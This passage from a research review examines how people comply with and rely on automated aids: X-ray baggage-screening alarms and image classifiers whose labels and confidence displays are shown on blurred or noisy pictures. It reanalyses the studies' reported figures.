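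|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to current software | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The first two aids had the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 1.9, and differed only in how much evidence triggered an alarm. Screeners complied much more often with the one that required more evidence. They complied about equally often with the first and third aids, although these differed greatly in sensitivity. Compliance followed the share of alarms that were true, not how well the aid distinguished explosives from harmless objects.

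In all three groups, the share of alarms that screeners acted on roughly matched the share that were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. It is a poor strategy if the screener can't tell which alarms are true. If 30% of alarms are true and a screener acts on a random 30% of them, they catch only 30% of the explosives that triggered alarms, and most of the bags they search are harmless. These screeners did better than random choice because they acted on true alarms more often than false ones. The 2022 figures fit the same pattern for devices in trays, where screeners acted on about 25% of alarms and 26% were true. For devices in bags, they acted on only about 18%.

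Screeners were confident about complete bombs and found 79% to 88% of them, even when their aid flagged only 21%. They hardly needed the aids, so the aids added little. They were less confident about bare explosives, and the two more sensitive aids helped them a lot. The aid that resembled current software flagged 86 of every 100 bare explosives, but screeners still ignored about half of these correct alarms.

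The aids helped more with difficult targets even though screeners complied less with alarms for them. Both results are possible because compliance includes targets that screeners would have found without the aid. As an invented example, suppose a screener without an aid finds 80% of complete bombs, the easy targets, and 30% of bare explosives, the difficult ones. With an aid that flags all of them, the screener finds 85% and 55%. Compliance with true alarms is then 85% for the easy targets and 55% for the difficult ones, but the alarms changed the outcome for only 5% of the easy targets and for 25% of the difficult ones.

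CASRA gives a similar explanation for the higher compliance on complete bombs: screeners could detect them well without an alarm. To measure how much an aid influences people, experimenters need to know what they would have answered without it. Experimenters can establish this for each trial by asking for an answer before and after the advice, but in screening experiments they usually have to compare groups.

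The cry wolf effect also benefited the airport. Screeners cleared most of the false alarms from the aid with the 20% rate, so they sent about as few harmless bags for searching as the other groups did. When fewer than half of alarms are true, CASRA recommends that airports instruct screeners to send every flagged bag to a second search instead of letting screeners decide. Newer machines that use computed tomography, which builds an image from many angles, may bring the false-alarm rate below 5%. That would weaken the cry wolf effect, but where explosives are very rare, most alarms would still be false.

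An alarm can also draw attention away from the rest of the bag. In an experiment with 112 trained screeners, they missed more knives when the aid raised a false alarm for explosives elsewhere in the image. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, by Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, reports the experiment in full, and CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) summarizes it. The screeners may have inspected the framed area, correctly decided that it was harmless, and then cleared the bag without searching the rest. A compliance rate doesn't measure this mistake, because the screener was right to dismiss the alarm. CASRA advises screeners to inspect the whole image after every alarm.

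### Screeners and students compared

Only one of these studies gave professionals and novices the same task. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students who had never screened baggage. The screeners had up to three years of experience, and European rules require them to do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to point at the suspicious object, to mark only the bag as a whole, or to give no help.

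Participants looked for guns and knives in images, half of which contained one. The aid never missed a target, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object in a bag that did contain a weapon. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

| | Screeners without aid | Screeners with aid | Students without aid | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
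| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | – | 4.3 | – | 4.0 |

The aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners', which was still much better. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly. The researchers had expected students to follow the aid more because they knew less and felt less confident, but the screeners complied with it more and relied on it more.

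Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners had a better idea than the students of how accurate the aid was. The screeners' compliance rate was close to the aid's accuracy when it gave an alarm (75%, according to the paper), and their reliance rate was close to its accuracy when it gave none (100%). On this view, students used the aid to reach a decision, while screeners used it to confirm one they had already made.

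The figures may simply reflect how often each group's own judgments would have matched the aid's. The screeners and students who worked without an aid provide an estimate of this. Judging by their average sensitivity and criterion, the screeners would have rejected about 59% of the bags that set off an alarm, and the students about 39%. This 20-point gap is slightly larger than the actual gap in compliance. The screeners would have cleared about 94% of the bags without an alarm, and the students about 89%, which is close to the actual reliance rates.

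If this estimate is right, screeners agreed with the aid more than students did because they were better at finding weapons, and alarms increased bag rejections by a similar amount in both groups. The absence of an alarm had little visible effect on either group. Expertise may still change how people use an aid, but these compliance rates don't show that it does.

There are other reasons for caution. The compliance figures exclude three of the fifteen screeners with the aid, who mostly turned it off, so the remaining twelve may have been unusually willing to use it. Students who trusted the aid more complied more (r = 0.56), while screeners showed no such relationship (r = −0.06), but correlations from groups this small are very imprecise. Guns and knives were also easy for the screeners to find. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that professionals might use an aid more as students do if they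 had to find explosives, for which they need more help.

### Time pressure

Having less time to look at an image can also make it harder to judge. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Participants saw the whole X-ray image for a fifth of a second, then had to move a small window over it with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of the image each person searched. In half of the trials, an aid labelled the whole bag as safe or dangerous without marking any object. It was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

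Participants with 10 seconds were right on 90% of trials, compared with 84% for those with 5 seconds. Overall, accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86%) than without it (88%). When a bag contained no weapon, participants with the aid searched less of the image before deciding. The researchers found no evidence that people under more time pressure depended more on the aid.

Rieger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which time pressure made people follow an aid more, and suggest that those people had so little time that they had no other choice. They also point out that their own task was fairly easy and their aid only moderately accurate, so it made sense not to depend on it too much. That explains the 10-second group well, since their sensitivity was 2.81, compared with 2.59 for the aid. It explains the 5-second group less well, since their sensitivity was only 1.96 and they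 could have gained from relying on the aid. Apparently they either didn't realize this or didn't act on it.

Time pressure also made participants require more evidence before they reported a weapon, much as clutter seems to have done for the certified screeners. Part of this change may come from the task's rules, because the researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon". Real checkpoints have no such rule, but a screener in a hurry could have a similar bias if clearing a bag is quicker than sending it for a search.

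### Alarms that mark the harder images

An aid could also tell screeners which of its judgements are doubtful, so they know where to look more carefully. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this in a simulated subway checkpoint. A simple version of the aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". A graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for bags it was less certain about. The images of these bags were also harder for people to search. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and each participant used it at only one of these accuracy levels.

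The extra labels contained useful information. At 90% accuracy, the aid would be expected to make ten errors in 100 images, six of them among the 16 images with one of the uncertain labels. Participants could have corrected many of the errors with little effort by concentrating on those 16. Yet at this accuracy they did worse with the graded labels, averaging a sensitivity of 1.87, compared with about 2.8 with the simple labels and 2.56 for the aid on its own. At 70% and 80%, the two versions didn't differ significantly.

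Zhou's explanation is that extra messages help when an aid often makes mistakes, but cause confusion and stress when people could do well by just following it. The interviews give this some support. Participants whose aid was right 70% of the time felt they had to check every "safe" image themselves and wanted more information from the aid, while those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice.

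However, each level had only six graduate students, so one or two people who misunderstood the labels could have produced the result. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one exclusion, that of a participant who was less accurate than the aid. Removing people for that reason makes the remaining participants look better compared with the aid. Almost none of the differences in trust between the versions were significant, and Zhou measured sensitivity and response times but not compliance or reliance. The drop in sensitivity could mean that participants overruled correct advice on images with an uncertain label, or that the labels distracted them on every image.

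## Blurred and cropped pictures labelled by an image classifier

An image classifier names what is in a picture. Someone who rejects its label still has to work out what the picture shows, whereas a screener who knows that a baggage aid's yes-or-no answer is wrong also knows the right one. Ingram and colleagues studied advice from an image classifier with 74 people, mostly students, and 160 pictures of everyday things such as animals, food and vehicles. They blurred half of the pictures and cropped them to hide part of the contents.

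The labels came from AlexNet, a now obsolete neural network from 2012. Its age matters little here, because the researchers chose the pictures so that half of the labels were wrong among both the clear and the blurred pictures. They apparently blurred only the copies that participants saw, not the files that AlexNet labelled. The blur therefore made the task harder for participants without making the labels less accurate.

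On each trial, participants first rated how familiar they were with the contents of the picture. *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023), a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiment in more detail, explains that this meant how well they could identify the contents. The label then appeared. Participants rated its accuracy and their trust in the classifier, and either kept the label or typed their own. They went on to the next picture without learning the right answer. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

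| | Correct label, clear picture | Correct label, blurred picture | Wrong label, blurred picture | Wrong label, clear picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier | 72 | 51 | 36 | 24 |
| Rated accuracy of the label | 92 | 59 | 34 | 10 |
| Labels accepted | 87% | 60% | 31% | 7% |
| Familiarity of the picture | 93 | 41 | 30 | 92 |

Participants accepted 47% of the labels on clear pictures and 46% on blurred ones, not a significant difference. But blur lowered acceptance of correct labels by 27 percentage points and raised acceptance of wrong ones by 25, and these changes almost cancelled out in the overall rate. Selectivity, the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong labels, fell from 80 points to 29.

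The same figures allow a rough signal detection analysis, in which accepting a correct label counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. Participants' sensitivity to whether a label was correct fell from about 2.6 for clear pictures to 0.7 for blurred ones, while their criterion for accepting a label changed little (0.2 for clear pictures and 0.1 for blurred ones). Ingram and colleagues suggest that participants were more likely to replace the classifier's labels on difficult trials, but this is true only of the correct labels.

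Participants could see from the clear pictures that this classifier was often wrong, so they had little reason to defer to it on the blurred ones. If difficulty only made people doubt themselves, they should have accepted more labels on the blurred pictures.

Even so, participants might have done better to accept more of the classifier's labels. Someone who can't recognize a blurred picture has little chance of typing the right name, whereas the label had an even chance of being right. Participants replaced 40% of the correct labels on blurred pictures, and probably lost many right answers by doing so. It is unknown how many wrong labels they corrected. *Calibrating Trust Towards An Autonomous Image Classifier Dataset Overview*, Ingram and Pollick's guide to the archived data, lists whether each participant accepted each label but has no entry for what they typed instead.

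### Why trust moved towards the middle

Trust was 48 points higher after a correct label than after a wrong one when the pictures were clear, but only 15 points higher when they were blurred. We would expect this from sensible people who can't check the labels. If half the labels are right and you can see nothing, a given label has a 50% chance of being right. Seeing a vague shape raises that chance somewhat if the shape fits the label and lowers it somewhat if it doesn't.

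The familiarity ratings allow a rough test of this explanation. Suppose that a rating of 41 means that participants recognized 41% of the pictures. Suppose also that they treated the labels on those pictures as they treated labels on clear ones, and accepted some fixed share, g, of the labels on pictures they couldn't recognize. The acceptance rates for blurred pictures then give two separate estimates of g:

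Correct labels: 0.41 × 87% + 0.59 × g = 60%, so g ≈ 41%

Wrong labels: 0.30 × 7% + 0.70 × g = 31%, so g ≈ 41%

The two estimates could have differed, so their agreement suggests that people judged the labels normally when they could see what a picture showed, and otherwise accepted about two in five labels, whether right or wrong. But the calculation is crude. A familiarity rating isn't really a percentage of pictures recognized, and Ingram mentions that a few participants found the wording of the question confusing. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a correct label might help someone recognize a blurred picture.

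The researchers point out that, among the blurred pictures, those with correct labels were more familiar (41) than those with wrong labels (30), so some of the difference in trust and acceptance may come from the pictures and not from the labels. Perhaps the pictures that AlexNet got wrong were also harder for people. By the same rough calculation, selectivity would have been about 33 points if all the blurred pictures had been as familiar as the correctly labelled ones, and about 24 if they had all been as unfamiliar as the wrongly labelled ones. Both estimates are far below the 80 points for clear pictures.

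The middling trust ratings may also come from the slider that participants used to give them. It went back to 50 before every trial, and participants had to use it before they could go on. Someone with no opinion could have nudged it and left it near the middle. Because the classifier was right half the time, a considered rating would also have been near 50, so the trust ratings can't separate the two explanations. However, the acceptance decisions show the same pattern, and they had no slider. A better test would use a classifier that is right 80% of the time. On blurred pictures, people who reason from its record should then give higher ratings, while people who neglect the slider would still end up near 50.

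It is also doubtful how well these ratings measured trust in the classifier as a whole. Participants were supposed to base them on their experience throughout the experiment. Because the pictures came in random order, such ratings should have been almost the same after correct and wrong labels. Instead, they rose and fell by an average of 48 points on clear pictures.

Participants seem to have based their trust ratings mainly on each label they were shown. On clear pictures, trust rose by about 0.6 points for every point of rated accuracy. For blurred pictures, the same relationship predicts trust of 53 for correct labels and 38 for wrong ones, both within two points of the actual ratings. Blur therefore seems to have changed trust almost entirely by changing how accurate the labels looked.

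Trust and acceptance did differ from each other when a label was nearly right. When the classifier labelled one picture of a rowboat as a speedboat, few participants kept the label, but their trust stayed relatively high. A yes-or-no detection aid can't give a nearly right answer like this.

### A classifier that is wrong half the time

Few people would choose to work with an aid that makes so many mistakes. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a dissertation on finding targets on the battlefield, cites earlier meta-analyses in which automated systems hurt performance when their reliability fell below about 70%. It cautions that this threshold comes from pooling very different studies.

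The threshold may not apply to a classifier that chooses among a large number of labels. If half the bags contain a weapon, a weapon detector that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, but a classifier that correctly names half of a varied set of pictures does much better than guessing. Participants seem to have recognised this, since they rated the classifier they used 4.6 out of 7 for helpfulness and, on average, would rather have worked with it again than alone.

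The classifier's low accuracy still limits what we can learn from the experiment about difficulty. If the classifier had been right 95% of the time, people who couldn't make out a picture would have had good reason to keep its label, and average acceptance might well have risen with blur. They would then also have kept most of the wrong labels. The flat average is probably specific to an aid that gave people little reason to either follow or ignore it. The loss of selectivity should be more general, since it comes from not being able to see the picture.

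Participants earned £6 an hour, and their mistakes had no consequences. They evidently made an effort, as they rejected 93% of the wrong labels on clear pictures. But a police officer sorting evidence might worry much more about one kind of mistake than another, and the experiment can't show what the officer would do with a blurred picture. The officer would also have practice with similar images, whereas these participants were mostly students with an average age of 26.

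About half of the participants were not native English speakers. Participants rejected 13% of the correct labels on clear pictures, perhaps in some cases because they didn't know the words, although the program had a button for reporting a label they didn't understand.

The order of events may also have affected how often participants accepted the labels. They had to rate how well they could identify each picture before they saw its label, so they probably formed an opinion first and were aware of how unsure they were. People who see the picture and label together, as in most real software, might accept more labels.

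Participants' general propensity to trust machines was only weakly related to their trust in the classifier. Merritt and colleagues had found that this propensity mattered more when an aid's performance was ambiguous, so Ingram and colleagues expected people with a high propensity to be more trusting on blurred pictures. The largest correlation with trust (Kendall's tau) was 0.14, for correct labels on blurred pictures. This means that, of two participants picked at random, the one with the higher propensity score would also have the higher trust rating about 57% of the time. The correlation was 0.12 for wrong labels on blurred pictures, 0.09 for wrong labels on clear pictures and 0.06 for correct labels on clear pictures.

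Three of these four correlations were statistically significant according to the paper, but the analysis seems to have counted each person four times, once for each block of 40 pictures. The published significance levels are about what you would expect from 296 separate people. With 74 people, none of the correlations would reach the usual threshold for significance. The pattern fits the researchers' prediction, but it is weak evidence that propensity matters more when pictures are unclear.

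People with higher propensity scores also accepted slightly more of the correct labels, but no more of the wrong ones. Ingram and colleagues take this to mean that these people remained critical of the classifier. These correlations are just as small (0.15 at most) and have the same statistical problem.

### Three ways of showing the classifier's confidence

A classifier like AlexNet calculates a probability for each possible label. Showing this probability could help people most on blurred pictures, where they have little other information. Each participant therefore used four versions of the program, one for each block of 40 pictures. One version showed no confidence information. Another coloured the label red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence, and a third gave a percentage. The most detailed version showed a bar graph of the five most probable labels.

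| Display | Trust | Labels accepted | Seconds per picture | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Coloured label | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |

The differences in trust were not significant (p = 0.18). Acceptance varied slightly between the displays overall, but no two displays differed significantly. Yet 93% of participants said they would prefer one of the versions that showed confidence if they had to classify another 1,000 pictures.

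Ingram and colleagues had predicted that the displays would raise trust, which is a questionable goal for a classifier that is wrong half the time. A good display should raise trust in correct labels and lower it in wrong ones, which might leave average trust unchanged. There is no sign that the displays did this either, because their effect on trust and acceptance didn't depend on whether the label was correct. The effect also didn't depend on whether the picture was blurred.

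The displays could hardly have helped on clear pictures, since people already judged about nine in ten labels correctly. There was much more room for improvement on blurred pictures, and one possible reason the displays didn't help there is that the confidence figures contained too little information. The figures averaged between 50% and 54% in each set of pictures, close to the classifier's overall accuracy, but the paper doesn't report how much higher they were for correct labels than for wrong ones. If the difference was small, using the figures would have helped participants little.

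The researchers suggest that people may have had trouble reading the displays, or that the classifier's frequent mistakes mattered more to them than anything the displays could add. Participants spent almost three seconds longer per picture with the bar graph than with no display, so they probably looked at it, but they didn't rate the work as more demanding.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Ingram calculated that about 108 participants would have been needed for a 95% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one found. But even the largest difference in trust was less than 3 points out of 100. In a follow-up experiment for the thesis, participants said they understood the classifier's decisions better when it highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced it.

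### Noise in simulated radar images

Spain instead made pictures unclear by adding random specks to simulated radar images, and also told participants after every trial whether they had been right. Participants saw each image for one second and then reported whether it contained an enemy soldier or vehicle. Enemies always faced left and friendly objects faced right, so a little noise could hide the one feature participants needed to tell them apart.

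After the image disappeared, an aid reported with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target could be present. On a quarter of the trials it gave no advice. The stated confidence was accurate, in that 75% of the images marked "75%" contained a target, and likewise for the other two levels. As in the experiment by Ingram and colleagues, the aid was equally good on clearer and less clear images. The analysis covered 80 students who had the aid and 26 who worked without it. Half of those with the aid believed it was an expert system, and half believed it was a novice one. Each student judged 96 images with moderate noise and 96 with heavy noise.

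Students rated their trust in the aid's advice after each trial on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 2.78 with moderate noise and 2.63 with heavy noise, a small but significant difference. But in questionnaires after each block of 96 images, the level of noise affected neither their trust in the aid nor their estimate of its reliability. Heavier noise seems to have slightly lowered their trust in individual pieces of advice, but not in the aid as a whole.

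Because the aid always indicated that a target might be present, Spain counted every "target present" answer as compliance. When the supposed expert aid showed 75% confidence, students complied on 73% of images with moderate noise and 82% of those with heavy noise. At 50% confidence, they complied on 51% and 64%. Students seem to have accepted more advice on harder trials.

But people also reported more targets on noisy images when they had no advice at all. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, reported an experiment with 41 students on the same task, some of whom may also have been in the dissertation's sample. It gives the share of harmless images in which students thought they saw a target:

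| Aid's advice | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 57% |
| 25% confident | 26% | 41% |
| 50% confident | 40% | 58% |
| 75% confident | 63% | 81% |

Heavy noise raised false alarms by 21 points without advice and by 15 to 18 points with it. The advice had about the same influence at both noise levels. Raising its confidence from 25% to 75% increased false alarms by 37 points with moderate noise and 40 points with heavy noise. Most of the extra compliance on noisy images therefore seems to be a greater readiness to report a target, which would have happened without the aid.

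Like blur, noise greatly reduced selectivity. On trials with 50% confidence, selectivity was about 24 points with moderate noise and only 3 with heavy noise, calculated from the counts in Spain and Bliss. Selectivity fell in both tasks, but average acceptance rose in this one and stayed flat in the picture-labelling task.

Students in Spain's dissertation should have followed the aid much more closely on the images with heavy noise. They started each block with 100 points and gained or lost one for every answer. Someone who never looked at the images could have answered "present" whenever the aid was 75% confident, "absent" whenever it was 25% confident, and guessed on the rest. This strategy would have given about 60 right answers out of 96 and a final score of about 124. Students with the aid averaged 127 with moderate noise but only 109 with heavy noise.

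With heavy noise, the students' own sensitivity was close to zero, so they would have been right most often by answering "present" every time the aid was 75% confident. Spain describes their 82% compliance rate as excessive because only 75% of those images contained a target, but complying on exactly 75% would have been probability matching, which is less accurate than always complying. The students' larger mistake was reporting a target on 41% of the noisy images for which the expert aid was only 25% confident.

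Spain also considered how well people noticed the aid's errors, but didn't measure this directly. With moderate noise, trust and compliance fell as the block went on. When the aid was 75% confident, for example, compliance dropped from 74% in the first part to 63% in the last. This pattern didn't appear with heavy noise. Spain suggests that students noticed more of the aid's errors on the clearer images and so lost trust in it.

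That is possible, but students learned the right answer after every trial at both noise levels, and they judged the aid equally reliable at both. An aid that gives a 75% chance of a target also hasn't strictly made an error when there is no target. Students may instead have become better at reading the clearer images with practice, and so needed the advice less. The accuracy ratings that Ingram and colleagues collected are more direct evidence about whether people notice errors. Without feedback, participants rated the accuracy of wrong labels at 10 out of 100 on clear pictures and 34 on blurred ones, so blur did hide some of the classifier's mistakes.

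## Images with measured noise, and classifiers that show their confidence

Ingram and colleagues gave everyone a classifier that was right half the time and blurred only the pictures that people saw. Researchers need to vary both the classifier's accuracy and how hard the task is for people to learn how the two combine. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a set of images that makes this possible.

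The researchers started with 1,200 photographs, divided equally among 16 categories such as bear, boat, clock and oven, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. They then added phase noise. Any photograph is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, some coarse and some fine. Phase noise shifts each pattern by a random amount, up to a set limit, so the patterns no longer line up and outlines become harder to see. The researchers used limits of 80, 95, 110 and 125 degrees to make four versions of each photograph, or 4,800 images in total. Then 145 people classified 200 images each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The results showed how hard people working alone found the images at each noise level.

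To vary the task's difficulty for the classifier without changing it for people, the researchers trained five neural networks on noisy images for different lengths of time. Networks without this training do badly on noisy images, but some that went through the training images ten times did better than people at high noise. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, networks that went through them only once did worse than people at the lowest noise level, but most did better than people at the highest. An experimenter can therefore keep the images equally unclear and give people a poor, average or excellent aid.

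People and networks also made different mistakes. On some images, at least four of the five networks were right but at most one of the six people was. On others, all six people were right and confident, but at most one network was right. These differences matter for advice because an aid that made the same mistakes as its user could not correct them.

### How often people switch to the classifier's label

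Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, had 132 people classify 256 images with eight levels of noise, from none to 170 degrees. On three quarters of the trials, participants could see a grid of the 16 categories beside the image, with darker green marking the labels to which the classifier gave higher probabilities. On the rest, they worked alone. They rated their confidence and learned the right answer after every trial. Each person had one of three versions of the same network. One version was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate.

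All three groups did better with the classifier than without it. The poor classifier was worse at the task than the group that used it, so that group can't have improved by copying all its labels and must have followed it selectively.

When people see the label and the picture together, it is hard to measure how selectively they rely on the aid, because they might have given the same answer without it, as in the baggage studies. Researchers from the same group therefore built a statistical model to estimate this hidden reliance.

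The model first uses the unaided trials to estimate each person's ability, a, and each image's difficulty, d. These give θ, the probability that this person would classify this image correctly alone:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

Here s measures how strongly ability matters for that image. For each aided trial, the model then predicts what the person would have answered without help, and how confidently. It assumes that people keep their answer if the classifier agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the classifier's label with probability α. When the label is correct, the chance of a correct final answer is:

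θ + (1 − θ) × α

When the label is wrong, the chance that the person ends up choosing it is w + (1 − w) × α, where w is the chance that the person would make the same mistake alone. In the model, w equals (1 − θ)/15 because there are 15 wrong categories.

Suppose people classify a noisy image correctly 40% of the time alone and 76% of the time after seeing a correct label. Then 0.76 = 0.40 + 0.60 × α, so α is 0.6. For a clear image, the figures might be 90% and 94%, which makes α 0.4. People agree with the advice more often on the clear image, even though it influences them less.

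The researchers fitted the model to the answers of 60 people who saw the image and the label together. To check the model, they asked another 75 people to answer before seeing the label and again afterwards, so that any switch was visible. Both methods gave the same pattern. People were most likely to switch when they were unsure and the classifier was confident, and they switched more often to the labels of more accurate classifiers, although nobody had told them how accurate their classifier was. People's average accuracy with the three classifiers was 57%, 62% and 68% when they saw the label straight away, and 56%, 61% and 65% when they answered first. Asking people to form an opinion first may have mattered less in the experiment by Ingram and colleagues than one might fear.

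Self-doubt clearly raised acceptance here. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar effect, with each extra point of initial confidence associated with 42% lower odds of adopting advice that contradicted the person's answer. Noise makes people less confident, which should make them switch more, but it also tends to make the classifier less confident, which should make them switch less. These are the same opposing effects that difficulty has, except that people could see the classifier's confidence on the screen and didn't have to infer it from its errors.

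The advice improved accuracy most at intermediate noise levels. People hardly needed help with clear images, and the classifier presumably wasn't very accurate on the noisiest ones either. So advice doesn't necessarily help people most on the images they feel least sure about.

To judge how well people used the advice, the researchers compared the participants' average strategy with randomly generated ones, each with its own switching rates for every combination of the person's and the classifier's confidence. The participants' strategy beat 97% of the random ones with the worst classifier, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the best. This is a lenient test, because many random strategies are absurd, such as ignoring a high-confidence classification when unsure and copying a low-confidence one when sure. The model also assumes that people either keep their answer or take the classifier's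 top label, but the grid often highlighted several labels, and someone could have taken the second darkest.

Still, these participants seem to have used advice much better than those who saw blurred pictures in the experiment by Ingram and colleagues. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that participants were helped by their expertise in recognizing everyday objects, by having to stop and rate their confidence, and by getting feedback on every trial. Ingram's participants also looked at everyday objects and rated how well they could identify them, so feedback is the most obvious difference between the two experiments.

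### Showing and hiding the classifier's confidence

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports a further experiment, which tested whether showing the classifier's confidence helped. The 135 participants classified 192 noisy images, answering each one before seeing the classifier's advice. For 66 people, the grid showed the classifier's confidence in shades of green. The other 69 saw only its top label, always in the same green. The table gives the effect of showing confidence, with the level of noise held constant.

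| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Percentage changes in odds look larger than the corresponding changes in accuracy. If people using the worst classifier were right on 55% of images without the display, 23% lower odds of being right would reduce that to about 48%. With the best classifier, 14% higher odds would raise an accuracy of 65% to about 68%.

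With the most accurate classifier, people who saw its confidence switched answers less often but were right more often than people who didn't, probably because the display helped them judge when to keep their own answer. With the least accurate classifier, people who saw its confidence switched more often and were right less often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that this classifier's confidence misled people, because it matched actual accuracy least well. They can't be sure, because the classifier's low accuracy could also explain the result. A better test would vary accuracy separately from how well confidence matches it.

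The extra switching has other possible explanations. The grid with confidence could show several candidate labels, so some of the switches may have been to the classifier's second or third choice. The analysis doesn't appear to allow for differences between participants. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 people, who each made 192 decisions, so a few unusually trusting people in one group could produce what looks like a highly significant effect.

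People switched more as noise increased, with or without the display. This supports the claim that people accept advice more readily on hard trials, but less strongly than it appears to. People can only switch when the classifier disagrees with them, which should happen more often when they are guessing. If the switching rate covers all trials, it would rise with noise even if people were no more willing to switch. The earlier experiment provides stronger evidence, because people who disagreed with the classifier gave way more often when they were unsure.

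Another experiment made pictures difficult by showing unfamiliar plants and animals rather than by distorting the images. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) had 201 people identify 19 plants and 13 animals from six possible labels. Participants answered alone, then saw the labels again as ranked by the classifier. About half also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label. The labels came from AlexNet, the network that Ingram and colleagues used, and its top-ranked label was correct for 59% of the pictures.

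| | Before advice | Ranked labels only | Ranked labels with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% |
| All pictures | 36% | 52% | 57% |

The probabilities raised accuracy significantly for plants but not for animals. People said they knew less about plants, so they had more to gain. The probabilities also raised confidence among people who said they knew little about animals and lowered it among those who said they knew a lot. This brought their confidence closer to their performance, which depended little on how much they said they knew.

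Yet anyone who always picked the top label would have been right 59% of the time, more often than either group. Seeing the probabilities may just have led people to pick it more often. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the probabilities helped anyone spot a wrong label. A shift towards the top label could also explain why similar displays of AlexNet's confidence made no difference in the experiment by Ingram and colleagues, where participants who rejected the classifier's label had to type their own.

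### When displayed confidence can help

A confidence display can improve decisions only if it shows lower confidence when the classifier is more likely to be wrong. It must also give viewers information they don't already get from looking at the picture.

A hypothetical classifier labels 100 noisy pictures and gets 70 right. It marks 50 labels as high confidence, of which 48 are right, and 50 as low confidence, of which 22 are right. A viewer who could identify 30 of the 50 low-confidence pictures without help should follow the classifier's high-confidence labels and ignore the rest. The viewer would then get 48 + 30 = 78 right, eight more than the classifier alone.

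Suppose the viewer also struggles with the low-confidence pictures and would get only 10 of them right. The classifier gets 22 right, so the viewer should still accept every label, as they would have done without the display. The confidence tracks the errors as well as before, but it no longer changes any decisions. If the classifier were instead right on 35 of the 50 pictures in each confidence group, its confidence would carry no information, and viewers who relied on it would only do worse.

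Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information about confidence improves accuracy at each level of noise. They used a statistical model to combine one person's answer with one network's, and varied whether the model was given how confident each of them was. Nobody in this analysis saw advice, so it shows what confidence can contribute when a computer uses it, not how people would use it. The figures are the accuracy of the combined answers.

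| Information used | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels only | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |
| Labels and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
| Labels and the network's confidence | 92.5% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 72.2% |

Adding the network's confidence to the labels raised accuracy by 3 points at the lowest noise and about 7 at the highest, so it helped most when the images were least clear. But when the model already included the person's confidence, adding the network's raised accuracy by only 3.6 points at the highest noise, because about half of the benefit came from information that the person's own doubts already provided. Users always have access to those doubts, so 3.6 points is the more realistic estimate of what displaying the network's confidence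 could add.

The switching experiments suggest why a confidence display is more useful on noisy images. When people were unsure about one of the clearer images, the best classifier was also unsure 72% of the time and highly confident only 14% of the time. On the noisier images, both figures were 36%, so the classifier's confidence often gave viewers new information. But a classifier's confidence isn't useful just because it differs from the viewer's. On noisy images, the worst classifier was highly confident about 41% of the time whether people were sure or not. Its confidence was almost unrelated to theirs, and may have had little to do with the right answer either.

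Displayed confidence can help even when it is inaccurate, though. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) exaggerated the confidence of advice on four tasks, such as judging the period of a painting or whether a comment was sarcastic, and participants did better with the exaggerated version. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for recognizing cities from photographs.

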